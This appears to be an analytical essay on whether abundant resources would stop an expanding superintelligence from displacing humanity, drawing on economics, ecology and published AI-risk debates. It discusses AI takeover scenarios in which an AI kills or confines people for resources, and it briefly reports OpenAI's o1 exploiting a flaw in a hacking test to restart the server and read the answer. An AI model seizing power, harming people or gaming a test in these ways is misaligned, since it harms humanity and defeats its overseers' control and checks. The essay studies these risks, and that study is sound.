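# Does resource abundance protect incumbents from displacement by expanding powers?

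## The argument that plenty makes toleration cheap

According to the argument from abundance, a weak population is safe from a strong and growing neighbour that can get nearly everything it wants elsewhere. People now make this argument mostly in debates about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that Earth is such a small part of the solar system that a superintelligence would have little use for it, even if its makers had failed to give it any concern for human beings. By the same reasoning, settlers with most of a continent still to fill should have had little need for the fields of the people who already lived there.

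The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early developer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued this way for years. At a 2017 summit, he predicted that AIs would realise that most resources lie in space, not in the thin film of the biosphere (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*, 2017). In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he again expected self-directed AIs to head for space to build more robots and factories. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he responded to the worry that smarter AIs would kill people by saying that people are smarter than ants but take little interest in them, and do not kill them just for being less smart.

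The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the chatbot Claude, adds a mechanism from ecology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of a single-celled organism in one flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. Species that depend on the same scarce resource cannot coexist for long unless each does best in a different place, as grass does above the tree line. Bardi thinks AIs and people now compete for land, which they need for solar panels and crops. The competition should ease once AIs move off the planet, since a panel in orbit receives about 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Even in this optimistic version, Bardi expects AIs to keep some equatorial land and mine whatever minerals remain, and the human population to be smaller and have less technology.

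Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), rejects the argument outright. He attributes it to effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants faster AI development, and replies that a billionaire's wealth is no reason to expect him to give you 77 dollars. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees partly with each side. He accepts that sparing humanity would take almost none of an AI's resources, but also that an all-powerful AI would end up killing people if it had neither a motive of its own nor an outside incentive to spare them.

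### How small the share is

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of a sphere of radius *d* gives *r*²/(4*d*²), or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Earth therefore intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

People themselves need far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them run on about 800 gigawatts. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same figure. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it covers only what bodies burn. Crops store at most a few percent of the light that falls on them, so feeding everyone from fields takes at least tens of times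 more.

Other comparisons give very different shares:

| What the power leaves alone | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by eight billion bodies | The Sun's whole output | About 2 in a quadrillion |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output | About 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Earth's mass | The solar system, including the Sun | About 1 in 330,000 |
| Earth's mass | The eight planets | About 1 in 450 |
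| Earth's mass | The four rocky planets | About half |

Earth's share of sunlight is trivial to an AI that can collect light anywhere, but Earth is half of the planetary material available to an AI that wants rock and metal and cannot yet work on the Sun or the gas giants. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader objected that the proper comparison is with the whole reachable universe, which would shrink Earth's share by a further factor of something like 10²⁰. Which comparison matters depends on what the power can reach and use when it decides.

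The sunlight figure gets so much attention because of the Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most or all of its light. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet dark and frozen unless its builders let light through.

Letting sunlight through to Earth is harder than leaving out a few panels. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap would drift out of line unless the builders kept steering collectors around it. The panels also give off infrared heat, which would cook Earth, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, unless the builders aimed it elsewhere. Because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point, a gap at Mercury's distance big enough to give Earth full daylight would let out about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light. That is some 30,000 times Earth's own share, because most of that light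 would miss the planet. Mirrors or a second layer of collectors could reduce the loss, and one part in 70,000 is still small, but Earth's share of the light is not a reliable measure of what sparing Earth would require.

### The argument in four steps

The following definitions let the argument be stated once for both people and machines. An *expanding power* is a growing society, state or AI system that can take resources others now hold. *Incumbents* are the people or beings who already live on and use those resources. *Displacement* occurs when incumbents lose their land or means of life, whether the power kills them, drives them off or confines them. Extermination is the extreme case. *Subjugation* is a different outcome, in which incumbents stay under another's rule.

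The argument then runs as follows.

1. The total resources open to the expanding power are vast.
2. Incumbents hold a tiny share of them.
3. So sparing the incumbents costs the power little.
4. A power does not displace those whose removal gains it little.

If all four are true, incumbents need not fear displacement, but they may still be subjugated. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that has no rivals and no concern for people, and finds that if it is patient enough, it does best by ruling people and taking part of what they produce. Humanity survives in that model because it is productive, not because the solar system is large.

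Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises when they are applied to the solar system as a whole. The problem is how they connect to the rest of the argument.

### Why a small share may not be a small cost

The *cost of sparing* is everything the power gives up by leaving incumbents in place, including any delay to its growth. Most of this is *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same resource. A rancher with ten thousand acres may badly want a neighbour's single acre if it has the only spring in the valley, because without it the rancher might lose most of the herd. The incumbents' tiny share of resources therefore implies a tiny cost of sparing only if their holdings are no more useful, acre for acre or watt for watt, than what the power can get elsewhere. Their holdings can be more useful simply because they are closer to the power.

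A resource is abundant in total if there is a great deal of it, and abundant at the margin if the expanding power can get one more unit elsewhere without giving anything up. Air is abundant at the margin, so nobody fights over it. Sunlight would be abundant at the margin for an AI that never needed more than a few gigawatts. But an AI that had already surrounded the Sun and could still use more would lose every watt that fell on Earth, even though the total supply would be as vast as ever.

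The argument therefore depends largely on whether the power's demand for resources has a limit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the pessimists' position that most goals a superintelligence might have would require abundant energy and computing equipment, and that it would at some point divert resources from human use, possibly up to all of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky adds that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. This seems right as far as it goes. In a world with many modest AIs and one insatiable one, the insatiable one would still build a swarm of solar collectors unless the others stopped it.

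A more awkward problem for the optimists is that the incumbents depend on the same abundant resources. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. When Schmidhuber's AIs leave the biosphere for the place where most of the resources are, they are mainly going to the Sun, and people live on sunlight. Bardi's separate niches have the same weakness. A ring of satellites around Earth leaves the fields below in daylight, but a full Dyson swarm does not, and the two species then compete for the same resource, as they did in Gause's experiments.

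Sparing humanity might still take few resources. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that it would take well under one billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, with delay accounting for the largest part. Of the options he ranks, preserving Earth would take the most. Keeping people physically alive, perhaps in shelters while industry wrecks the biosphere, would take less, and keeping them only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains, might take as little as a trillionth. An AI with a weak reason to spare humanity could well choose one of the options that use fewer resources, and people confined to a shelter on a ruined planet would count as displaced for the purposes of this report.

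### Why a small cost may not mean safety

The fourth premise is about motives, and no quantity of sunlight can establish it. Let *C* be the cost of sparing. Let *V* be the value that the power itself places on leaving the incumbents where they are, and let *R* be the net loss it would suffer from removing them, through fighting, lost trade or punishment by others. A power that acts on its interests spares the incumbents when

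*V* + *R* > *C*.

Abundance can only make *C* smaller. If *V* and *R* are zero, any positive *C*, however small, is enough to doom the incumbents. If *V* is large, the power will spare them even when resources are tight. Yudkowsky uses the 800-gigawatt figure to make this second point. He argues that an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could do it on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so it would not need a big solar system. Abundance makes a difference only in the range between these cases, where the power has a weak reason to spare the incumbents. Much of the argument about AI is about whether we will be in that range.

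An expanding power's indifference protects incumbents only while they are not in the way of anything it wants to do. Schmidhuber's ant analogy therefore does not settle whether abundance protects them. People bear ants no malice, and ants remain numerous, but builders pour concrete without checking the site for nests and destroy any that are there.

Several writers have tried to supply the missing motive. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, training on human writing might leave AIs with enough concern for people that they would not let humanity die out when saving it took trivial resources, although humanity would have lost control of its future. This claim concerns *V*. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), addressed to a hostile machine, gives it instrumental reasons not to exterminate its makers. Those reasons concern *R*, as do the sanctions and rival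 AIs in some versions of Thompson's model.

*R* need not be positive, however. Incumbents who might fight back, or build a second superintelligence to oppose the first, give the power a reason to remove them even if it doesn't want what they hold. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects humans to resist, and largely for that reason expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the amount of sunlight the power would give up by sparing humans would have little to do with the outcome.

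### What would count as evidence

In its strong form, the argument holds that plenty is sufficient for toleration, so a power with enough resources elsewhere leaves incumbents alone, whatever it thinks of them. One clear case of a power displacing people while it had comparable land free and within reach would refute that. The weak form holds only that plenty makes displacement less likely or slower, and a handful of bad cases cannot refute it. The useful test is to follow one power over time, or compare two similar powers, and see whether displacement increases as free land runs out while military strength and attitudes stay about the same.

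Good evidence for either form would be incumbents who were weak, had no protector and little to sell, and lived on something the power could have used, yet kept it for generations while the power grew in other directions. Other cases can look similar without showing that plenty protected anybody. A people may keep its land because the land is too dry or too diseased for anyone else to want, which means they held nothing of value to the power. They may also keep it because the power would have lost too many soldiers taking it, which means *R* was high.

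Researchers can directly study some of the relevant facts about AI: whether trained systems give any weight to existing beings when doing so means giving something up, whether their demand for resources levels off, and how much protecting Earth would slow industrial growth. They can't learn a machine's *V* from history, but they can learn how often a low *C* was enough to save people when their neighbours' *V* was close to zero.

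## Why a small cost still needs a reason to pay it

The fourth premise of the argument from abundance is that a power does not displace people when it would gain little by removing them. One defence is that a power with enough of everything stops wanting more, so the incumbents' land is worth nothing to it. The other is that almost any power will have some weak reason to leave people alone, and a weak reason is enough when doing so means giving up little.

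### Wants that run out before resources do

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), David Hume imagined a world of such "profuse abundance" that even the greediest person had everything he could want without working. He thought nobody there would have invented property. A man whose coat was taken could reach out for another just as good, so he would lose nothing, and rules about whose coat it was would be useless. In his earlier *Treatise*, in a passage reprinted as *Justice and Property*, Hume argued that generosity would have the same effect if people looked after each other's interests without being made to. In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, abundance reduces *C*, the cost of sparing the incumbents, to zero, and generosity makes *V*, the value the power places on them, large.

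Hume's condition for abundance is that there is enough of everything to satisfy even the most voracious appetite, with resources left over. Whether the solar system meets that condition depends on how much the AI wants, so we can't tell just by surveying planets and sunlight.

Hume also did not think the weak were safe in the world as it is. Later in the same section, he considered rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak ever to make them regret how they treated them. He thought people would owe such creatures gentle treatment out of humanity but nothing out of justice, and that the creatures could own nothing against their masters' will. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians this way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. For creatures like these, *R*, the loss a power would suffer from removing them, is about zero,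 so their safety depends entirely on *V*.

Yudkowsky argues against hoping that AIs will be satisfied with limited resources, because some agent will always use more. He expects companies to replace an unambitious AI, and he argues that modest wants are unstable even within a single AI. A lazy AI able to build a tireless servant might do so because that would take the least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, one open-ended goal is enough to give it a use for more energy. He cites humanity as a precedent, since many people were content with a hut and barely enough food, but the species kept taking more land and forging stronger metals.

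His evidence from actual AI is weaker. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a hacking exercise, but the server o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test software, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. This shows that o1 persisted at a task with a definite end, but not that it had unlimited wants.

There is a reasonable case that some AIs would have bounded wants. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) considers AIs that care only about surviving, protecting their reward signal, or finishing one huge but finite job. One planet more or less would matter little to any of them. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt allows that some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth, perhaps because they dislike change.

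Even an AI with a bounded goal, such as keeping one thing true forever, can always use more resources to make success slightly more certain, for example by adding backups or defences. Each extra planet is worth very little to such an AI, but probably more than nothing. Satiation therefore makes *C* extremely small for AIs with bounded goals, and it protects people only if those AIs are in charge of the others.

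### Arnault's 77 dollars

For an AI that can use more resources, sparing Earth means giving some up. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and $77 is about the same share of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He wouldn't notice the loss, but he won't send you the money just because you ask.

Yudkowsky says he is not accusing Arnault of meanness. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted it, and that desire would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. If he instead handed out $77 at a time at random until he was broke, he could make about 2.2 billion gifts. There are many more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular one would very probably get nothing.

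I think the analogy succeeds against the fourth premise but is a poor guide to how a rich agent would behave. When Arnault keeps his $77, the stranger who asked for it is no worse off, but an AI that takes Earth's sunlight kills everyone who depends on it. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 would pay it to avoid running him over. In a closer analogy, Arnault could save $77 by demolishing a house with a family inside. Nearly any billionaire would forgo the saving, partly because of the police and partly because he cares at least slightly whether the family dies. The case made by Yudkowsky's opponents depends on an AI having that slight concern.

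In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI without that concern will harvest the biosphere whenever it gets more energy out than the harvest uses, however much it already has elsewhere. He is answering people who expect an indifferent AI to leave us alone because it has no reason to go out of its way to kill us. They tend to compare the energy in living things with the energy in the Sun and conclude that the AI would go for the Sun, but Soares replies that it can take both.

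Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. Across the whole planet, living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules, slightly more than the sunlight that reaches Earth in a day. A complete Dyson swarm would collect the same amount in about 50 microseconds, so the biosphere would interest an AI as fuel only early in its growth. But even if an indifferent AI never burned the biosphere, it would still freeze it by enclosing the Sun.

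People often object that humans are far more powerful than cows and have not wiped them out. Soares answers that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful to them, and he expects the herds to shrink if laboratories learn to grow good meat. The number of horses and mules in the United States has already fallen this way, from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, although the country had no shortage of pasture. Most of the remaining horses are kept because somebody likes horses. An AI that felt the same way about people would keep some of us, though the decline in horses suggests it might not keep very many.

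### A minute cost needs only a minute motive

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Soares had left out the quantities in a reply to him. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a tiny preference for people to live would outweigh the gain, and an AI would kill people merely for their resources only if it were almost completely indifferent to them.

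Christiano compares this with what people already spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would be completely indifferent. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

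Christiano acknowledges that small preferences can also work against people. If a slight liking for people is enough to save them, a slight dislike is enough to doom them, and so is a slight preference for some other use of Earth in particular. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes listed things an AI might mildly prefer to do with the planet, such as filling it with intelligent life of its own design or saving the ecosystem from the people in it. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive somewhere else would take few resources, even for an AI with such plans.

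Greenblatt makes the same case as Christiano but is more specific about how a small motive could fail. An AI might be too impatient to accept a short delay, or rival AIs might be in a race where none of them can risk one. An AI might also never get round to acting on the motive. He says people and organisations almost never do a good job of very minor priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take very few resources, because the attention they need is a bigger burden than the task itself. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at this than people are.

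A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave a related reason to doubt that slight caring would survive a long plan. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of picking the option that favours people at each of ten stages. If the choices are independent, the chance that it favours people at every stage is one in ten billion. But a competent planner's choices aren't independent. An AI that had decided to build shelters, or had rewritten its own code so that it could not harm people, would not have to make that decision again at each stage.

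### Where a motive might come from

Greenblatt thinks that training could easily leave AIs with some respect for what existing beings want, even without much effort at safety beyond what customers demand. Current AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful and considerate. He notes that humans have some of this respect although evolution did not optimize for it. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI could have a general norm against trampling on whoever is already there, which would protect intelligent octopuses as well as humans. I find this version the most plausible because it gives existing people a claim that improved copies of them would not have.

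Against this, *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness has many details that could have turned out differently, because evolution selected for offspring and kindness was only one of many traits that happened to help. A very different mind that filled in those details in its own way could end up with something no human would recognise as kindness. Soares rates it moderately likely that an AI will care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build that something rather than keep us. He compares this to conservationists with unlimited power, who might preserve nature but remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the scenery to their taste.

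A less obvious objection is that broad kindness may take a lot of resources. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would need to save much more of the biosphere, which would take more resources than keeping a few billion people in shelters.

**Trade with other powers.** Humans could offer an AI little that it couldn't produce more efficiently itself, but others might give it something in return for preserving them. An AI that spread through the galaxy could meet aliens who cared about evolved species and had something to trade. Some writers add *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other is reasoning in the same way. Greenblatt expects that at least some powerful beings somewhere care about the survival of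 species like ours, and thinks that even a tiny fraction of them would be enough if they devoted a fair amount of resources to it.

The weakness of this idea is that the customer decides what to buy. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people regard as being as bad as death, but a commenter on the Redwood Research notes finds it surprising that the bidder would want exactly what people want. The commenter compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, which is less convincing when there are several possible gods with different demands. Some aliens might pay for humanity to live freely under its own star, while others might prefer a frozen copy in perfect condition, or a zoo. A stored copy would also suit an AI that doesn't yet know who its customers will be, since it could sell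 the copy to almost any of them later.

Matolcsi proposes a way to give even a completely selfish AI a reason to behave. Suppose that people, or beings much like them, one day build a superintelligence that does what they want and settle a large part of the universe. They could then simulate a great many worlds in which an AI has just seized power. A simulated AI that left people free on Earth would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that harmed them would get, at best, a server to run on. An AI that had just seized power in our own world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations.

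Suppose the AI assigns probability *p* to being in such a simulation and values planets equally. By sparing people, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*. It should therefore spare them if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/11. If sparing people would actually delay the AI rather than lose it a planet, Matolcsi would raise the reward to match.

Matolcsi reports three objections from Soares. First, humanity's chance of success may be so small that no survivors would have enough to give. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, it happens about once in 4 × 10²² tries, and the survivors couldn't give even one star for each failed world. Second, the survivors would have to guess what the failed worlds' AIs wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Third, they might prefer to keep the planets for themselves. Matolcsi replies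 that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation roughly like ours succeeding, not the chance that ours succeeds from today. He adds that simulators can see what a simulated AI wants, and that only a few people need to contribute, of whom he promises to be one.

The weaknesses he lists himself seem to me at least as serious. There may be so many possible simulators, with such different preferences, that the AI can't work out which to satisfy. Or the AI may be too pragmatic to be moved by arguments of this kind, and prefer to take the planet it already has within reach. The scheme has the great merit of not requiring the AI to care about anyone, but it requires the AI to reason in one quite particular way before it does anything irreversible.

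### What people think the odds are

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated how likely AIs would be to keep people alive after a takeover, by which he means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He thinks it about 85% likely that such AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. That gives about a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the chance that the motive is not enough from 20% to about 15%. The possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly helps a little more.

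That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. He then adds other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| A positive wish to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
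| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die in expectation |

"In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition or uploads them against their considered wishes, so these estimates include some deaths in which a digital copy of the person remains.

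Greenblatt became less optimistic in later comments. He put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on them at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give AIs a reason to do so at about 75%, if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If those conditions always held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. But the conditions may not hold, and Greenblatt agrees that the motives are correlated, since if people on reflection wouldn't bother to rescue other people, AIs and aliens are less likely to do so too. The combined figure should therefore be lower than 84%. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them,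 to perhaps 35%, and left extinction at about 25%.

Other people think the motive is much less likely. One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance of any caring at all at no more than 10–15%. That included about 1% from training, 1% from trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had succeeded where we failed, and 5–10% from aliens. The reader put training so low because an AI whose concern for people was sound enough to last would probably not have taken over in the first place. Another commenter thought genuine niceness was no more than about 25% likely, and gave trade as much as 1% only because their whole way of thinking about it might be wrong.

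In his 2026 reply, Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He expects people to fight back, and he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh the resources needed for a shelter against the value of distant galaxies, because when today's models defy people, they are more often confused or playing a malicious character than calculating.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and I wouldn't put weight on the difference between 25% and 35%. The numbers are more useful for showing where the disagreement lies. If we keep Greenblatt's 20% chance that small motives don't suffice but replace his 85% with the reader's 10–15%, the chance that people survive industrial expansion falls from about 70% to about 10%. The people in these exchanges are arguing about the motive, and hardly any of them dispute that keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of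 the total resources.

### A slight preference may buy nothing at all

Another objection is that an AI might care a little about preserving Earth and still not do it. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes gives the example of valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Someone with those tastes and no particular love of variety would stock only peaches, rather than fill one per cent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI that valued a preserved Earth at one per cent of the best alternative might preserve nothing. A billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, and there would be many things the AI would rather do with a galaxy.

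Suppose an AI will eventually control a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and gets 1,000 units of value from every star it uses as it likes. Its utility is *linear*, meaning that the last star is worth as much to it as the first. For such an AI, the reader who gave 10–15% assigned a value of 10 units to a star handed over to humans and −1 to killing one existing person.

Suppose first that the AI's only concern for people is the 10 units of value it gets from each star left with humans. It cares about how matter is used and has no special concern for anyone already alive. A star put to the AI's favourite use gives it 1,000 units, so it leaves humans none of its 10²⁰ stars, even though it cares about people at one per cent of the strength of its other interests. It would still leave them none if a star left with humans gave it 999 units.

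The penalty for killing all eight billion people is 8 billion units, as much as the AI values 8 million stars. It would give up our Sun to avoid that penalty. Whether it would also slow its industrial expansion, as the reader concluded, depends on how much it would lose by slowing down. If it would lose one galaxy, the loss is 100 billion stars at 1,000 units each, or 10¹⁴ units. That is 12,500 times the penalty, so it kills everyone. It would give up a galaxy to spare them only if it valued each existing life at more than 12.5 stars.

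| How the AI cares about people | If sparing them costs one star | If sparing them costs one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| A star left to humans is worth 10 units, and killing carries no penalty | Takes the star | Takes the galaxy |
| Each existing life is worth 1 unit | Spares them | Kills them |
| Each existing life is worth 20,000 units | Spares them | Spares them |
| It reserves a billionth of everything for them | Spares them | Just spares them |

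The second row is a problem for the argument from abundance. Suppose that sparing people always means giving up a billionth of whatever the AI can reach. An AI confined to one galaxy would have to give up 100 stars, and it would do so. If the same AI could reach a billion galaxies, it would have to give up a whole galaxy, and it would refuse. Abundance has made the AI more dangerous, because the sacrifice grew with the resources in reach while its concern for people stayed the same. Abundance helps when the sacrifice is a fixed amount and the AI reserves a share of its wealth for people, or when additional stars matter less to it as it gets richer, which is a milder form of satiation.

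Greenblatt accepts most of this. By a small motive he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources when the choice comes, and he agrees that an AI interested purely in the final arrangement of matter would lack it. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural. He says that even people who lean towards maximising total happiness mostly wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. His critic replied that caring in proportion to one's wealth describes humans and committees well, but not an AI trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which the AI is rewarded for results.

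They are both right, at least about humans. According to the annual *Giving USA* count, Americans have given roughly two per cent of national output to charity for decades, so their giving has multiplied along with that output. Researchers could test whether an AI that learned from human writing would keep that habit after heavy training for results, by offering present systems larger and larger prizes for the same small harm. Compensation from outside, as in Matolcsi's scheme, avoids the problem, because a linear agent will give up one planet for a good enough chance of ten.

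### What people do for other species

Humans are the only expanding power whose treatment of much weaker beings we can measure today, and they set aside far more than a billionth of their resources for nature. The *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, found that protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* counted about $220 billion of spending in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature. That is about 0.2% of world output, or roughly two million times a billionth of it. Some of this is self-interest, since people also need clean water, pollinated crops and places for recreation.

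The same people go on destroying habitat. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* put deforestation over the previous decade at 10.9 million hectares a year, an area about the size of Cuba, though this was down from 17.6 million in the 1990s. The UN Environment Programme found that for every dollar spent on nature in 2023, more than $30 went to activities that damage it. Nearly all of that money funds ordinary business, such as farming and energy, and hardly any of it is intended to reduce the number of animals.

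This is less damaging to Christiano's argument than it looks. People clear forests because farmland is valuable, and giving up a third of the world's farmland would cost them far more than a billionth of their income. A motive worth 0.2% isn't strong enough to make them do that, and no one claimed it was. But the figures do show that a power can sincerely care about the weak, spend real money on them, and still displace them.

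The cases where rescue was cheap are closer to the AI case, and some of those rescues still failed. Biologists watched the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, decline for years. By early 2009 perhaps 20 were left, and experts urged the Australian government to have some caught for breeding. The government agreed in July. In August, the capture team found one bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has recorded another since. In *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012), Tara Martin and colleagues blamed slow decisions and unclear responsibility. The rescue would have cost very little, and nobody wanted the bat to die out. This is Greenblatt's third kind of failure, in which the motive exists but nobody acts on it in time.

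Even successful conservation can look bad from the animal's side. In 1987, biologists caught the last wild California condor, which brought the whole species, 27 birds, into captivity. There are now more than 500 condors, many flying free, and conservationists rightly count this as a triumph. But the goal was to save the species, and for several years that meant keeping every condor in a cage. An AI with the same attitude to humanity could meet its goal by keeping only a few thousand of us.

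People also tend to protect land they didn't much want. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, in *High and Far* (2009), compared protected areas with other land in 147 countries. In most countries, the protected land was higher, steeper and further from roads and cities, so it was less likely to have been cleared anyway. A small motive can protect a lot of remote mountainside but very little land beside a highway. For an AI built on Earth, the land the incumbents live on is close and easy to use, so a small motive would protect little of it.

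## Why nearby resources are worth more than distant ones

Economists showed two centuries ago that the value of a piece of land depends on how it compares with the best land still free. A country can have an enormous amount of free land that is a poor substitute for the land already held. The third step of the argument from abundance can therefore be a mistake, because it treats everything the incumbents hold like a remote mountainside, which is easy to leave alone.

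### Rent and the margin

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), began with a newly settled country that has far more good land than its people can farm. Nobody there pays rent, because anyone can get an equally good plot for free. The argument that abundance protects incumbents is strongest under these conditions, and it holds, because a newcomer has no reason to want an occupied field when the empty one beside it is just as good.

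Ricardo made an exception for land with "peculiar advantages of situation", and he knew that land also differs in quality. Suppose that three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (a quarter is about 290 litres) for the same labour and capital. While first-grade land is free, it earns no rent. Once a growing population has to farm the second grade, a first-grade plot earns its holder ten quarters a year, because a farmer does as well paying ten quarters for it as farming second-grade land for free. When people start farming the third grade, the rent rises to twenty. It rises even though the first plot's soil hasn't changed, because the *margin*, the best land still available for free, has got worse.

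The margin can also improve. If a better crop rotation lets the first two grades feed everyone, the third falls out of use and the rent of the first drops from twenty quarters to ten. Ricardo expected this relief to be temporary, since cheaper food would eventually lead to a larger population. He also noticed that farmers sometimes respond to growth by investing more in land they already farm. A second round of investment in a first-grade plot might yield another 85 quarters, more than the 80 from a fresh third-grade plot. By the same reasoning, a growing AI would keep adding machines to its sites on Earth as long as that produced more than starting elsewhere.

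### A plot ten miles from the market

Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a landowner in northern Germany, worked out the effect of distance in *The Isolated State* (1826). He imagined a single town in the middle of a flat plain with the same soil everywhere. Every farmer sells in the town, so the farmers who live further out pay more for transport. Let *p* be the price of one acre's yearly crop, *c* the cost of growing it and *t* the cost of carting it one mile. An acre at distance *d* then returns

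(*p* − *c*) − *td*

a year. Now suppose that incumbents hold a plot at distance *n*, and that the nearest free land is at distance *f*. A settler who takes their plot instead of the free land gains

[(*p* − *c*) − *tn*] − [(*p* − *c*) − *tf*] = *t*(*f* − *n*).

This gain is the *location rent*, the extra yearly return from a nearby site compared with the best free site further away. The price of the crop and the cost of growing it cancel out, and the amount of free land does not enter the calculation. Another million acres at distance *f* would not change the settler's gain, but free land closer to the town or cheaper transport would reduce it.

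Suppose an acre at the market returns 10 a year and transport costs 0.1 per mile. The incumbents' plot, 10 miles out, returns 9. If the nearest free land is 60 miles out, it returns 4, so the incumbents' plot is worth 5 a year more. At 5% interest, that permanent gain has a capital value of 100. If there is free land 12 miles out, the plot is worth only 0.2 a year more, or 4 in capital value.

| Nearest free land | Transport cost per mile | Extra yearly return from the plot | Capital value at 5% |
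|---|---|---|---|
| 12 miles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 60 miles | 0.1 | 5 | 100 |
| 60 miles | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 miles or more | 0.1 | 9 | 180 |

In the last row, carting the crop 100 miles uses up everything it earns, so free land at that distance is worth nothing, however much of it there is.

The settler gains by taking the plot only if doing so costs less than the capital value. In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, the cost of sparing, *C*, is 100 when the free land is 60 miles away and 4 when it is 12 miles away. Suppose that removing the incumbents would cost the settler 50, counting the fighting, the lost trade and any reluctance. The incumbents are then in danger when the free land is 60 miles away and safe when it is 12 miles away, though a visitor might describe both countries as nearly empty.

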